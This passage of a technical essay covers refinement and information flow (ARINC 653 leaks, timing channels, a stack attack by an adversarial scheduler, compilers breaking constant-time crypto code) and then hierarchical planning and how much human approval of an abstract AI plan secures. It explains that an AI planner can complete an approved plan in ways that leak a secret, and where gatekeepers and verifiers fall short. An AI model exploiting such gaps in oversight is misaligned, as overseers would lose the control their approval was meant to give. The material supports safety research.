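- An action step corresponds to a particular step of the specification, which the same thread must perform and which must have the same visible effect.

Two states of the implementation must also look alike to a thread exactly when the corresponding states of the specification do. Adding 1 to the counter fails this test, because thread 1 can see the change but it corresponds to nothing in the specification. In a correct version that uses a lock, all the steps before the lock is released are silent, because no other thread can read the message queue until then. Releasing the lock corresponds to the specification's single "send" step.

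The rule that the same thread must perform both steps closes a gap in an earlier method, which Sun and colleagues call transparent trace refinement. That method required only that any visible change in the implementation also occur in the specification. A forbidden message from thread 1 to thread 3 could then count as a permitted one from thread 2 to thread 3. The new method distinguishes the two, so it can handle policies that let information reach someone only through an intermediary. In one case study, a sealed-bid auction, bids reach the other bidders only through a publisher, who announces the result after the auction closes.

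The other case study is message passing in the multicore version of ARINC 653, an avionics standard for operating systems that keep programs in separate partitions. Sun and colleagues found two leaks in it, both of which two of them had already reported, with other colleagues, in the single-core version. In one, a sender receives an error when the recipient's message queue is full. The recipient can therefore signal to a sender it isn't allowed to contact by choosing whether to take messages out of a full queue. In the other, a program can guess the identifiers of another partition's communication ports and use those ports. The repaired version checks who owns a port and silently discards messages when the queue is full, so senders no longer find out whether their messages arrived. The proofs cover a model that Sun and colleagues translated from the standard by hand, not the code of an actual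 operating system, and they leave out timing.

### Proof effort and lost refinements

Sun and colleagues report that their refinement proof for ARINC 653 has 848 lines, plus 57 to define how the two versions correspond and 48 for the security checks. For the auction, the figures are 620, 53 and 46. The security checks make up about 5 or 6 per cent of each total. The two case studies took four and three weeks. The researchers conclude that preserving secrecy adds little to the work of an ordinary refinement proof. This is plausible for programs like these, where a lock makes it easy to identify the step at which an operation takes effect, but it may not hold for parallel programs without such a clear point. The specification also needs its own security proof.

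The method's larger drawback is that it excludes any specification that leaves open a choice whose outcome an observer can see. Murray and colleagues' condition for seL4 has the same restriction.

The framework therefore combines the two repairs. It restricts refinement, as Mantel and Morgan do, but also bans the visible choices that they wanted to keep. Sun and colleagues argue that the ban does little harm in practice, since several verified operating-system kernels comply with it. But for seL4, complying took almost half of the team's work on information flow.

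## When the details can be seen in new ways

In the leaks described so far, the implementer mostly removed executions that the specification allowed. McLean deliberately kept added detail out of the explanation, but real implementations add details that the specification omits, such as running time, memory accesses and intermediate steps. A correct refinement proof can still fail to cover what an observer learns from these details.

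### What the translation leaves out

The *interpretation function* mentioned earlier, here written α, translates each concrete trace t into an abstract trace α(t). Clarkson and Schneider apply it to a whole system one trace at a time:

α(C) = {α(t) | t ∈ C}.

C then refines A under α when

α(C) ⊆ A.

Composing two interpretation functions gives another interpretation function, so refinement steps still chain. If α leaves every trace unchanged, the definition reduces to the earlier one, C ⊆ A.

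The proof that refinement preserves trace properties still works, but its conclusion is weaker. If every trace of A is in P, then α(C) ⊆ P, which is about only the translated traces. Two concrete traces with the same translation either both meet an abstract requirement or both fail it, however much they differ otherwise.

The earlier policy forbids writing to the network after reading from a file. Suppose the abstract specification mentions only file reads and the messages the program sends, while the implementation also looks up the addresses of web servers. Each lookup sends a server's name over the network, and a programmer could hide part of the file in that name. If α omits lookups, an execution that reads the file and then makes such a lookup translates into one that reads the file and sends nothing. The translated execution satisfies the policy, and the refinement proof is valid. Refinement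 therefore preserves safety only for events that the abstract vocabulary can express, and a side effect it leaves out can still do the harm the policy was meant to prevent.

The guarantee therefore depends on the choice of α. An α that turned every concrete trace into the same harmless abstract trace would make every system a refinement. Clarkson and Schneider note that established kinds of interpretation function must meet further conditions. Refinement mappings, for example, must preserve the externally visible parts of the state. But that helps only if the specification lists everything that is visible from outside. A stricter α could translate every event it has no rule for into a forbidden one. The developer would then have to account for the lookups, but also for many harmless additions.

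Secrecy has the same problem. In the one-bit system, the program "always output 0" passed every test so far. Suppose that it takes 1 millisecond when the secret h is 0 and 2 milliseconds when h is 1. With the time included, its traces are

(0, 0, 1 ms) and (1, 0, 2 ms).

If α drops the time, only (0,0) and (1,0) remain, and together they satisfy generalized noninterference, observational determinism and Morgan's condition on the shadow. But anyone with a good enough clock can still read the secret. For the same reason, the information-flow proof for seL4 does not rule out timing channels.

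### A correct stack that reveals a secret

Added steps can cause a leak even if the observer sees nothing new. *Putting Strong Linearizability in Context* (Attiya and Enea, 2019) shows this with a stack that several threads share. A push puts an item on top, and a pop removes the top item and returns it. The abstract stack is *atomic*, meaning each push or pop happens in a single step.

The program has three threads:

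- Thread 1 pushes 0, then pops an item and stores it in the visible variable low1.
- Thread 2 pushes 1, then pops an item and stores it in the visible variable low2.
- Thread 3 waits until both of those pushes have finished, pushes 2, and then reads a secret bit, high.

A scheduler decides which thread takes the next step. It may use everything that has happened so far, including the value of high. The requirement is that no scheduler can ensure that low1 always equals high, or that low2 always does.

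The program meets this requirement with the atomic stack. Suppose that 0 is pushed before 1. (The other case is the same with 0 and 1 exchanged.) A pop before thread 3 reads high can't depend on high, so its result will be wrong for at least one value of high. Thread 3 pushes 2 before it reads high. If neither thread has popped by the time of the read, the two pops will return 2 and 1. If only one has popped, the other will return 2 when the first pop came before the push of 2, and 1 when it came after. No pop after the read can therefore return 0, so none can match high when high is 0.

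Now replace the atomic stack with one by Afek and colleagues, which stores its items in an array and uses a shared counter to mark the first unused position. A pop reads the counter, then searches backwards from that position and takes the first item it finds. Other threads can run between the reading and the search, so a scheduler can do the following:

1. It lets thread 1 push 0 and then thread 2 push 1.
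2. It lets both threads begin their pops, and suspends them as soon as they have read the counter.
3. It lets thread 3 push 2 and read high. The 2 is beyond the positions that the suspended pops will search, so neither will find it.
4. If high is 1, it lets thread 1 search first, and thread 1 takes the 1. If high is 0, it lets thread 2 search first. Thread 2 takes the 1, which leaves the 0 for thread 1.

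In both cases, low1 ends up equal to high.

Each of these executions is correct on its own, because the atomic stack could have given the same results if both pops had happened, in the right order, just before thread 3 pushed 2. They meet the usual standard of correctness for shared objects, *linearizability*, which requires overlapping operations to give results that they could have given if they had happened one at a time. Attiya and Enea note that linearizability is equivalent to refinement for an atomic specification.

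To get the results 0 and 1 with the atomic stack, the scheduler has to settle the order of the pops before thread 3 reads the secret. With the array version, it can wait until afterwards, so its choice can depend on high. The same delay causes trouble for randomized algorithms. If thread 3 flipped a coin instead of reading a secret, the scheduler could make low1 match the coin every time.

The attack works only if the scheduler reacts to the secret, which ordinary schedulers aren't designed to do. Attiya and Enea model the scheduler as an adversary, a common assumption in work on randomized algorithms.

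### Settling the order without hindsight

*Strong linearizability* is a stricter standard that excludes this stack. It requires a function f that maps every execution τ, finished or not, to a one-at-a-time order of operations f(τ) that explains the results. If τ₁ is the beginning of τ₂, then f(τ₁) must be the beginning of f(τ₂), so later events can only add operations to the end of the order.

The array stack can't meet this condition. After step 3, thread 3 has finished pushing 2, so the order must already contain that push. The pops will return 0 and 1, so both must come before the push of 2, since the first pop after it would return 2. The order must therefore already fix which pop came first. But if high is 1, thread 1's pop has to be first, and if high is 0, thread 2's does. The execution is the same in both cases until thread 3 reads high, so no single order works for both.

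Attiya and Enea extend the idea to specifications that aren't atomic. In *strong observational refinement*, every scheduler for a program using the concrete object must have a counterpart for the same program using the abstract object that produces exactly the same set of program traces. The schedulers settle all of the object's choices but can leave open the program's own choices, such as inputs and coin flips.

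Because the sets are equal, this kind of refinement preserves every hyperproperty that the program with the abstract object satisfies under every scheduler. That condition is demanding because some scheduler will settle the object's own choices in the worst possible way, so secrecy can't depend on those choices being unpredictable.

A developer can prove strong observational refinement with a *forward simulation*, which matches each concrete step with zero or more abstract steps as the execution unfolds. In a proof of ordinary refinement, the developer sometimes has to see what happens later before deciding how to match a step. The scheduler in the stack example exploits this same hindsight. Attiya and Enea proved that a forward simulation exists if and only if strong observational refinement holds.

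Derrick, Doherty and colleagues (2021), in *On Strong Observational Refinement and Forward Simulation*, found that the proof fails for infinite executions. In their counterexample, two threads each try to add a number to a shared variable, and each has to start again whenever the other interrupts. A scheduler can make them interrupt each other forever, so that neither finishes. With an atomic addition, both would finish. A forward simulation still exists, because it can match each failed attempt with no abstract steps. Derrick and colleagues therefore also require every step that matches no abstract step to decrease some measure of the concrete state, one that can't decrease forever. They prove that a forward simulation meeting this condition does imply strong observational refinement.

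Some useful objects have no strongly linearizable implementation, or only slow ones. Attiya and Enea suggest changing the specification in such cases so that it shows the freedom the scheduler has. One of their examples is an algorithm that repeatedly reads an array cell by cell until two successive readings agree. It doesn't strongly refine the specification "take one instantaneous snapshot and return it", but it does strongly refine "take several instantaneous snapshots and return any of them". The array stack can also have a specification of this kind, in which the items are only partly ordered. A secrecy proof for the three-thread program would fail against that specification, so the developer would discover the leak before relying on the implementation.

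### Adding time and memory to the model

Strong observational refinement compares program traces, so it doesn't detect a timing leak unless those traces record time. *On Compositional Information Flow Aware Refinement* (Baumann, Dam and colleagues, 2021) deals with refinements that add new state and let the observer see more. The new state might be a clock or the contents of the processor's cache, a small, fast memory for recently used data.

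Like Morgan, they require a refinement to preserve ignorance. They define the observer's ignorance in a run as the set of all runs that look the same to the observer. The concrete version of the run has its own set, which accounts for anything new the observer can see. When this set is translated back into abstract terms, it must leave the observer as ignorant as the abstract run did.

The timed version of "always output 0" fails this test. In the abstract system, the run (0,0) looks the same as (1,0), so the observer's ignorance is {(0,0), (1,0)}. In the concrete system, the run (0, 0, 1 ms) looks different from every other run, so translating it back gives only {(0,0)}, and the observer can rule out a secret that was possible in the abstract system.

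As in Morgan's theory, the abstract model defines which leaks are acceptable. But it can't protect a secret that first appears in the implementation. Suppose an implementation creates an encryption key that isn't in the abstract model and prints it without ever using it. Printing the key reveals nothing about the abstract secrets, so the refinement passes. Baumann and colleagues point out that, for this reason, their refinement doesn't automatically preserve noninterference. A developer who wants to protect the key has to require that separately.

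A more fundamental problem is that the method loses *sequential composability*: two refinements can each preserve ignorance, yet fail to do so when one program runs after the other. A simple case shows how this can happen. Suppose that the abstract programs are two steps that do nothing, and the implementations are these:

- The first loads a certain item into the cache if h is 1 and removes it if h is 0. The observer can't see the cache directly and learns nothing.
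- The second reads that item and finishes sooner if it is in the cache. The observer learns whether it was there, but if the initial state of the cache has nothing to do with h, this reveals nothing about h.

When the two programs run one after the other, the time the second takes reveals h. Morgan designed the original definition so that a refinement that is correct on its own stays correct inside a larger program. That guarantee no longer holds once the implementation has state that the specification doesn't describe, because one program can leave a secret in that state, and the next can reveal it.

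Baumann and colleagues solve this by attaching *relational* conditions, which compare two runs, to each refinement. They show that if one refinement has the precondition P and the postcondition Q, and the next has the precondition Q and the postcondition R, then the two together preserve ignorance, with the precondition P and the postcondition R. In the cache example, the second program would need the precondition that the cache is the same in any two runs that have looked alike so far. The first program can't guarantee this, so the proof fails where the two programs meet. The drawback is that developers have to find conditions that fit together and prove them for every part of the system.

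Baumann and colleagues used the method on an oblivious RAM, which hides which memory locations a program uses. In *A Case Study in Information Flow Refinement for Low Level Systems*, Guanciale, Baumann and colleagues (2022) then applied it to a separation kernel, a small kernel whose main purpose is to keep programs apart. They showed that a simple key manager can leak information once the refinement includes the cache and timing. Standard countermeasures against cache-based timing attacks made the refinement preserve ignorance again.

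### Constant-time code after compilation

Researchers have measured such leaks in compiled programs. A compiler turns source code into machine code that produces the same results, but it may generally change how the program computes them. Cryptographers try to prevent a program's timing from revealing secrets by using *constant-time programming*, in which no branch or memory address may depend on a secret. The program's running time can still vary for other reasons.

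For example, the obvious way to choose between x and y according to a secret bit is an if-statement, which branches on the secret. A constant-time program instead builds a mask that consists entirely of ones if the bit is 1 and entirely of zeros if it is 0. It then calculates

(x AND mask) OR (y AND NOT mask).

This formula selects the right value with the same operations in both cases. But a compiler may replace it with an equivalent if-statement, which puts the branch back in. If only the results matter, the compiled program is a correct refinement.

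Schneider, Lain and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Bad*, measured how often this happens in eight widely used cryptographic libraries. They compiled the libraries for six processor architectures, using nine versions of the GCC compiler and fourteen of LLVM, with up to seven optimization levels. Of the 6,608 planned combinations, 5,716 compiled successfully. They then ran each cryptographic function eight times in an emulator and compared the branches and memory addresses for different secret keys. They fixed all randomness, so any difference had to come from the key. They filtered out leaks already in the source code, though they say this filtering was imperfect.

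They found at least one branch that depended on a secret in 429 of the compiled programs (7.5%) and at least one memory access that did in 368 (6.4%). Some programs had both. The problems appeared in five of the eight libraries:

| Library | Issues flagged | Function with the most issues |
|---|---|---|
| HACL* | 7,109 | RSA (6,729) |
| Botan | 5,499 | Curve25519 (5,000) |
| BearSSL | 507 | RSA (400) |
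| BoringSSL | 224 | ECDSA (120) |
| Libsodium | 2 | Curve25519 (2) |

The percentages are more informative than these totals, because the tool counts a code pattern again in each place it appears. The study didn't consider OpenSSL, WolfSSL and MbedTLS because their RSA code relies on blinding, which uses random values to hide variations in timing, so their absence from the list doesn't show that they are safer.

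HACL* is the most striking case, because its developers had formally verified that the source code was free of such leaks. One of its functions uses a mask to choose between two values. LLVM versions 13 to 15 replaced the mask with branches on RISC-V and 32-bit x86 at every optimization level except the lowest. On armv7 and MIPS, some versions produced code that used the secret to calculate the address of the value to load. The proof about the source code was still correct, but it didn't apply to the compiled program.

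Turning off optimization reduced the number of problems but didn't eliminate them. With GCC, Botan's 128-bit addition contained a secret-dependent branch on MIPS and 32-bit x86 even without optimization. Newer compilers tended to introduce more problems than older ones, and the number rose sharply starting with LLVM 12, which began to simplify masks more aggressively. So a compiler update can remove a library's protection even if the library's code hasn't changed. Small changes to the source can also remove it. Moving part of the mask calculation into a separate function caused a leak in one function that had compiled safely.

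The study doesn't show how many of these leaks an attacker could exploit. Schneider and colleagues counted every dependence on a secret, whether or not it would reveal anything useful. Eight runs can also miss a leak that occurs only for rare keys, so a program with no flagged issues may still leak.

### What a verified compiler can guarantee

One solution is to use a compiler with a proof that it preserves constant time. Schneider and colleagues give CompCert, a C compiler, as an example. To state such a guarantee, one adds to each trace t the sequence leak(t) of branches taken and memory addresses accessed. A program is constant-time if, for all executions t and t′ with the same public inputs,

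leak(t) = leak(t′).

Being constant-time is a form of observational determinism in which the observer can also see which branches the program takes and which memory addresses it accesses. The theorem for the compiler is that if the source program is constant-time, the compiled program is too.

The compiled program doesn't have to take the same branches or use the same addresses as the source, because that requirement would rule out most optimizations. The compiler may remove a branch or combine two memory accesses, as long as the resulting branches and addresses don't depend on the secret. A proof therefore has to compare two executions of the compiled program with each other, as well as with the source. An ordinary compiler correctness proof compares one compiled execution with one source execution, so it can't detect that a new branch depends on the secret.

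The theorem doesn't help a program that already leaks in its source code. Few developers use such compilers, because they support fewer architectures than GCC and LLVM and produce slower code. Schneider and colleagues' other main option is to verify the machine code directly, which avoids the compiler but requires expertise in each type of processor. In both cases, the guarantee covers only the kinds of leakage included in the model. If a processor takes longer to divide some numbers than others, a program can reveal a secret through the time a division takes, even if it branches the same way and uses the same addresses for every secret.

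## What a hierarchical planner promises about an abstract plan

A hierarchical planner also starts from an abstract description and adds the details later, but it chooses those details to reach a goal. Researchers who study such planners therefore ask whether the planner can complete an abstract plan successfully. Someone who approves the plan without ever seeing the details needs to know that every way of completing it is acceptable, which is a much stronger requirement.

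### Tasks, methods and a plan to buy equipment

Wolfe points out in *Hierarchical Methods for Optimal Long-Term Planning* that earning a doctorate can take millions of actions if each word read and each key pressed counts as one. Planning each of these actions individually isn't feasible. A hierarchical planner instead reasons about *high-level actions*, such as giving a conference talk, and works out later how to perform them. Actions the agent can carry out directly are called *primitive*.

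A common way to write such plans is a *hierarchical task network* (HTN), a set of tasks with constraints on their order. The planner also has a description of the starting state, a list of primitive actions and a list of *methods* that each replace a task with a network of smaller tasks. It applies methods until only primitive actions remain and it can put them in an order that works from the starting state. Each time it picks a method or an order, it settles an open choice.

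Suppose an AI system proposes this plan for buying a piece of equipment:

1. Request quotes from suppliers A, B and C, in any order, on a public portal.
2. Buy from one of them, within a confidential price ceiling.

The method for the first task replaces it with three requests, which can be made in any of six orders. The second task has one method for each supplier, and the planner may use a method only if that supplier's quote is within the ceiling.

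Suppose the ceiling is £10,000 and A will quote £9,200, B £9,800 and C £10,700. The system can then buy from A or B, so the plan has 6 × 2 = 12 complete executions. Anyone watching the portal can see which of the six orders the system used, but the planner treats them as equally good.

### The downward refinement property

An older way to plan at an abstract level, from a system called ABSTRIPS, is to ignore some of the conditions that actions require. Bacchus and Yang, in *Downward Refinement and the Efficiency of Hierarchical Problem Solving*, illustrate it with a robot that has to get from one room to another and leave the door between them closed. If the abstract level ignores whether the door is open, "go to the other room" is a complete abstract solution. At the concrete level the door is closed, so the planner fills the gaps around that action:

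open the door; go to the other room; close the door.

Bacchus and Yang count this as a proper refinement because it still contains the abstract plan. If one ignores the door again, opening and closing it become unnecessary, and removing those two actions leaves the original plan. This condition stops a planner from discarding the abstract plan and starting over.

A hierarchy has the *downward refinement property* if every abstract solution can be refined into a concrete one, provided the problem has a concrete solution. When the property holds, the planner never has to abandon an abstract solution and look for another. *The Downward Refinement Property* (Bacchus and Yang, 1991) gives conditions that guarantee it.

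The property can fail in the supplier example if the abstract level ignores the price ceiling. "Request the quotes, then buy from C" is then an abstract solution, but C's quote is £700 above the ceiling and no available action lowers it. The planner has to go back and choose A or B. If all three quotes were above the ceiling, the problem would have no concrete solution, so the property would not require any abstract plan to have a completion.

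If we read an abstract plan as the set of all executions that complete it, choosing one of them is a refinement. The plan to buy from C has no completions, so its set is empty, and Clarkson and Schneider exclude the empty set. A person could correctly conclude that no execution of this plan exceeds the ceiling, but only because the plan can't be carried out.

Bacchus and Yang call the property a strong requirement that hierarchies don't often meet in practice, and *The Fast Downward Planning System* (2011) also says that planners can rarely guarantee it in real domains. In experiments with two planning systems, Bacchus and Yang found that abstraction may even slow a planner down when a hierarchy lacks the property.

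They explain this with a model in which each abstract solution has B possible refinements at the next level, and each solution can be refined further with probability p. If p is at most 1/B, a solution has on average at most one refinement that can itself be refined. In a hierarchy with many levels, the planner then almost always reaches a dead end, unless something else guarantees that a path to a concrete solution exists. With six possible refinements, for example, p would have to exceed 1/6.

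Bacchus and Yang also give a test that can confirm the property in advance. For every pair of actions that could follow each other in an abstract plan, it searches for a short sequence of more detailed actions that fills the gap between them without disturbing anything at the abstract level. Because the test only tries sequences up to a fixed length, a hierarchy can fail it and still have the property.

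### A plan that works if the planner chooses well

Ignoring conditions makes abstract plans easy to find but unreliable. Marthi, Russell and Wolfe (2007), in *Angelic Semantics for High-Level Actions*, instead describe each high-level action by what it can achieve. For a state s and a high-level action h, REACH(s, h) is the set of states that some implementation of h can reach from s. The lecture slides *Automated Planning* give the rule for two actions in a row:

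REACH(s, [h₁, h₂]) = the union of REACH(s′, h₂) over all s′ in REACH(s, h₁).

If s₀ is the starting state and G is the set of states that meet the goal, a plan p succeeds when

REACH(s₀, p) ∩ G ≠ ∅,

that is, when at least one reachable state meets the goal. The semantics is called *angelic* because it assumes that whoever settles the open choices will do so helpfully. In this case the assumption is reasonable, since the planner settles them itself. Morgan's programs have an imagined demon in the same role, and a guarantee there has to hold whatever the demon chooses.

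Consider a looser version of the supplier plan, "request the quotes, then buy from any supplier", where the goal is to have the equipment for at most £10,000. Let a state record which quotes have arrived and what the system has bought. All six orders lead to the same three quotes, so the first step has only one reachable state, q. The second step has three:

REACH(q, buy) = {bought from A for £9,200, bought from B for £9,800, bought from C for £10,700}.

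Two of these meet the goal, so the plan succeeds. The planner can commit to it before deciding which supplier to use.

Under this definition, every successful abstract plan has a completion that reaches the goal, so the downward refinement property holds automatically, as Marthi and colleagues show. But the exact reachable set may be hard to compute, so they also use two approximations. A lower approximation contains only states the agent can reach, and an upper approximation contains every state it can reach and perhaps some it can't. The plan works if the lower approximation includes a goal state, and it can't work if the upper one includes none. Otherwise the planner has to examine the plan's details.

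### One good completion or all of them

A person who won't see the details needs a different test. Let G now be the set of final states that the person would accept. Instead of asking whether some reachable state is in G, they should ask whether all of them are:

REACH(s₀, p) ⊆ G, with REACH(s₀, p) ≠ ∅.

The second condition excludes plans that have no completion. The two tests give different answers for the looser version of the supplier plan:

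| Plan after the three quotes | Possible purchases | Does some completion stay within £10,000? | Do all completions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy from any supplier | A, B or C | Yes | No |
| Buy within the ceiling | A or B | Yes | Yes |
| Buy from C | C | No | No |

The looser plan is harmless if the planner's goal includes staying within £10,000, because the planner will then not buy from C. If the goal is only to obtain the equipment, buying from C also counts as success, and the angelic test does not prevent it.

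Even "buy within the ceiling" can fail the person's test if they have a requirement they never mentioned. Suppose they need the equipment by Friday and only A can deliver by then. Buying from B would still meet the planner's goal, but the person wouldn't accept it. The person's test therefore has to be based on what they would accept, which may be narrower than the goal they wrote down.

A person can predict more of the outcome if they know how the planner chooses among successful completions. *Admissible Abstractions for Near-optimal Task and Motion Planning* (2018) presents a version of angelic search that also bounds costs. If the search returns a plan, no other refinement of the top-level action is better. With price as the cost, a planner like this would buy from A, so the person could predict the supplier. They still couldn't predict the order of the requests, because all six sequences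 cost the same.

Final states also omit the steps that led to them. A system that bought from C, cancelled and then bought from A could end up in an acceptable state after exceeding the ceiling. To rule this out, the person has to check complete executions. Refinement then preserves any trace property they have checked.

For requirements on final states, the person could also use the approximations that Marthi and colleagues developed for the planner, but with their roles swapped. The person can approve the plan if the upper approximation lies within G, because it contains every reachable state. They should reject it if the lower approximation contains a state outside G, because the system could end up there. So a planner's descriptions of its actions may already contain what a reviewer needs, even if the planner only checks for one good completion.

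Knoblock's *ordered monotonicity* property requires that no refinement of an abstract plan change any of the facts described at the abstract level. The downward refinement property requires only that at least one refinement preserve the abstract plan. Bacchus and Yang note that ordered monotonicity is often so strict that a hierarchy can satisfy it only by collapsing to a single level. A single-level hierarchy has no abstract plan to approve separately from the concrete one.

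### Sound abstraction

A theory of agent programs gives conditions under which the two tests agree. *Abstracting Situation Calculus Action Theories* (Banihashemi, De Giacomo and Lespérance, 2024) describes an agent twice, once abstractly and once in detail. Both descriptions use the situation calculus, a logic for how actions change the world. A *refinement mapping* translates each abstract action into a program of concrete actions, which may leave some choices open, and each abstract fact into a condition on the concrete state.

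Their example is an agent that takes a shipment from a warehouse to a cafe. The abstract action "deliver" becomes "unload, then get a signature", and the abstract fact "delivered" becomes "unloaded and signed for". The abstract action "take route A" becomes "take some road to location L1, then some road from there to the destination". The agent decides later which roads to use.

An abstract situation matches a concrete one if they agree on every abstract fact. The abstract description is a *sound abstraction* if, for every way the world could be according to the concrete description, there is a way it could be according to the abstract one such that:

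- The two starting situations match.
- From matching situations, an abstract action is possible exactly when its program can run to completion.
- Performing the action and completing its program lead to matching situations again.

Banihashemi and colleagues prove that if a sound abstract description guarantees that a plan can be carried out and will achieve a goal, then the concrete description guarantees that some refinement of the plan achieves it. Which refinement works may depend on facts that the concrete description leaves open. For instance, the description might specify that one of two roads is closed but not which one.

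This still guarantees only that one good completion exists. But they also show that if one completion of an abstract plan achieves an abstract goal, every completion does. An abstract action has only one possible result in the abstract description, and every way of completing the action's program has to match it, so all completions lead to the same abstract facts.

The agent can therefore refine the actions one at a time, without ever having to revise an earlier action because of a later one. It may still have to look ahead within an action, since the wrong road to L1 might leave it with no open road onwards.

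The abstract description can contain less information than the concrete one. In the delivery example, it omits the fact that the shipment is a priority one, so finishing the journey by route B counts as possible. The concrete description includes that fact and rules out route B, which is closed to priority shipments. The abstraction is still sound, because it never guaranteed that route B would work. A person reading an abstract plan should therefore check whether the plan is guaranteed to work or merely hasn't been ruled out.

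### Choosing what the abstract plan mentions

In the supplier example, suppose the abstract facts are "the quotes have arrived", "the equipment has been bought" and "the price was within the ceiling". All 12 executions of the original plan end with the same values for these facts. If the action is "buy from any supplier", some executions stay within the ceiling and others don't, so no sound abstraction can include that action as a single step. Requiring a sound abstraction would expose the fault in the looser plan.

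If the abstraction also includes the fact "A supplied the equipment", then even under the original plan that fact is true after some executions and false after others, because the system may buy from A or B. Banihashemi and colleagues suggest two ways to handle such cases. The designer can use more abstract facts, here by leaving out who supplied the equipment, or split the action, here into "buy from A" and "buy from B". Both can make the abstraction sound, but only the second lets the person who approves the plan choose the supplier.

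Soundness, like a refinement proof that uses an interpretation function, guarantees nothing about details that the abstract description leaves out, such as the order of the requests. It also covers only the situations between abstract actions, so a program may do something unwanted during an action and undo it before the action ends.

The same limit applies to reports after the event. Banihashemi and colleagues give conditions under which each sequence of concrete actions translates back into a single sequence of abstract ones, so that a client or manager can follow what the agent is doing. Without these conditions, the translation can be ambiguous. If abstract action X can be done by C or D, and Y by D or E, someone who sees D can't tell whether the agent was doing X or Y. But even an unambiguous translation leaves out details. All 12 executions of the supplier plan would produce the same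 report, that the system requested the quotes and bought the equipment.

Banihashemi and colleagues also describe work that constrains the agent instead of relying on its choices. A *supervisor* enforces rules written in the abstract vocabulary and leaves the agent as much freedom as those rules allow. The researchers refine this supervisor into a concrete one that enforces the same rules on the detailed actions. This gives a guarantee about every permitted execution, which is the kind of guarantee a person needs.

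### Replies the planner doesn't control

The quotes in the supplier example have been fixed so far, but in reality the suppliers choose them. Applying the angelic test to those choices would be a mistake, because suppliers have no reason to pick the prices that suit the buyer.

*Abstraction of Nondeterministic Situation Calculus Action Theories* (2023) therefore separates what the agent does from how the environment reacts. A strong plan reaches the goal whatever the environment does. If one exists at the abstract level, and the agent can always complete the abstract actions in practice, then some refinement of it is a strong plan at the concrete level. The guarantee covers every reaction of the environment but still only one way for the agent to settle its own choices. For the supplier plan, it would cover any combination of quotes for some choice of order and supplier, but a person who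 doesn't control that choice needs the guarantee to hold for every choice the agent could make.

Other extensions add probabilities. In one that Banihashemi and colleagues describe, the strictest form of abstraction gives every abstract statement the same probability at both levels. A person could then approve a plan with, for example, a 99% probability of staying within budget, and that figure would also be correct for the detailed model. This version covers static models, which have no actions, but later work extends the approach to agents that act.

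### Where the abstraction comes from

All these guarantees depend on somebody having written the two descriptions and the mapping between them correctly. Researchers have started to automate parts of this work. *A Syntactic Approach to Computing Complete and Sound Abstraction* (2024) shows how to compute an abstract description from a concrete one and a mapping, if the mapping meets certain restrictions. Banihashemi and colleagues report that another system can check whether a suitable abstraction exists. In experiments on standard planning problems, it did so in reasonable time for medium-sized cases.

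Banihashemi and colleagues note that researchers have used language models to help define planning domains, and suggest that the models might also help generate useful abstractions. They still expect a human designer to revise the requirements and adjust the mapping. An abstraction proposed by a language model would need the same soundness check as any other, since a plausible description of an action can leave out one of its effects.

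A plan that a language model writes in ordinary English doesn't come with a refinement mapping. "Buy the equipment from one of the suppliers" doesn't specify whether the system may pay a deposit, accept a different model or sign up for a maintenance contract. Until somebody defines which concrete actions count as carrying out that step, there is no definite set of completions to check, whether by the planner's test or the person's.

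## What approval of an abstract AI plan secures

The supplier plan is a small example of an arrangement several researchers have proposed for powerful AI systems, in which people set the direction and check proposals while the systems work out the details. Drexler calls it an *open agency*. Generative models produce many different plans for a given goal, other models critique them and help people select one, and task-oriented agents carry out the chosen plan in small steps with fixed budgets and schedules. People can read these plans, but they may not be able to read plans inside a single agent that both plans and acts. Drexler has large tasks in mind, such as building a factory, but also mentions travel planning, where the limited task is making the reservations. The proposal calls for human guidance and oversight but doesn't require a person to approve every plan.

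Approval is more explicit in davidad's *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, an early draft that its author now calls largely outdated. Stakeholders receive reports on a proposed policy and decide collectively, perhaps by weighted majority vote, whether to deploy it. The policy works at a high level of abstraction to save computation, and it delegates tasks that need detailed perception to short-lived policies with narrow goals. The stakeholders therefore approve an abstract policy, and other components settle many of the details later.

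The author, David Dalrymple, then developed the idea at ARIA, a British research funding agency. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) proposed a "gatekeeper" that keeps an autonomous agent within specifications people have agreed on. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of such approaches. Each has a *world model*, which predicts the effects of the AI system's outputs; a *safety specification*, which defines the acceptable effects; and a *verifier*, which produces a proof or a probability bound. People audit the model and the specification instead of each plan, but many different behaviours can meet the same specification, so people are still approving something that leaves choices open.

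ARIA's programme has since shifted its focus to tools for mathematical modelling and verification. In May 2026, Ammann wrote in *Safeguarded AI*, a second version of the programme's thesis, that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely. Ammann expects that as AI systems do more of the proof work, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people must still understand and audit.

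### When approval carries over

Approval works well for requirements on single executions. Suppose a person has checked that every execution of the supplier plan requests three quotes, makes at most one purchase and stays within the price ceiling. These guarantees hold however the planner settles the details, provided it stays within the plan and the plan's vocabulary covers everything that matters. In his draft, davidad relies mainly on such requirements, and hopes to find understandable features of individual trajectories such that keeping them all near zero makes existential safety very likely. "Every trajectory keeps these features near zero" is a trace property, so refinement preserves it.

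Now suppose the person also wants to keep the ceiling secret. The portal shows the quote requests to all three suppliers, but the purchase is private. (If the purchase were public, buying from C for £10,700 would reveal that the ceiling was at least that high, whatever the order of the requests.) Because the plan allows all six orders with every ceiling, it satisfies generalized noninterference. The argument that approval doesn't protect the ceiling has four premises:

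1. The person approved a plan that leaves the order of the requests open.
2. Their concern about the ceiling is not subset-closed, so a refinement of an acceptable plan can violate it.
3. The planner knows the ceiling when it chooses the order.
4. An observer sees the order, and knows or can learn the choice rule.

So the person can't infer from their approval that the ceiling will stay secret. It might, if the planner always uses alphabetical order, but the person would need to know that separately. The premises about the open order and the type of concern show that some permitted way of completing the plan leaks the ceiling. The other two mean that this planner could complete it that way and that someone could benefit from the leak.

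The same problem affects guaranteed safe AI if the specification includes secrecy. Dalrymple and colleagues allow specifications to include hyperproperties, which reward functions typically can't express. They also recommend that the world model overestimate the possible effects where feasible, so that it includes everything that could happen and perhaps some things that couldn't. This is cautious for a subset-closed requirement but unsafe for generalized noninterference, because the extra executions may be the ones that make the secret look safe, and the real system may not have them.

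Dalrymple and colleagues say that a verifier may check either the AI system or its output. If the output is one concrete plan, checking it is enough to verify a trace property but not secrecy, because secrecy depends on what the system would have produced with a different secret.

### How much the order reveals

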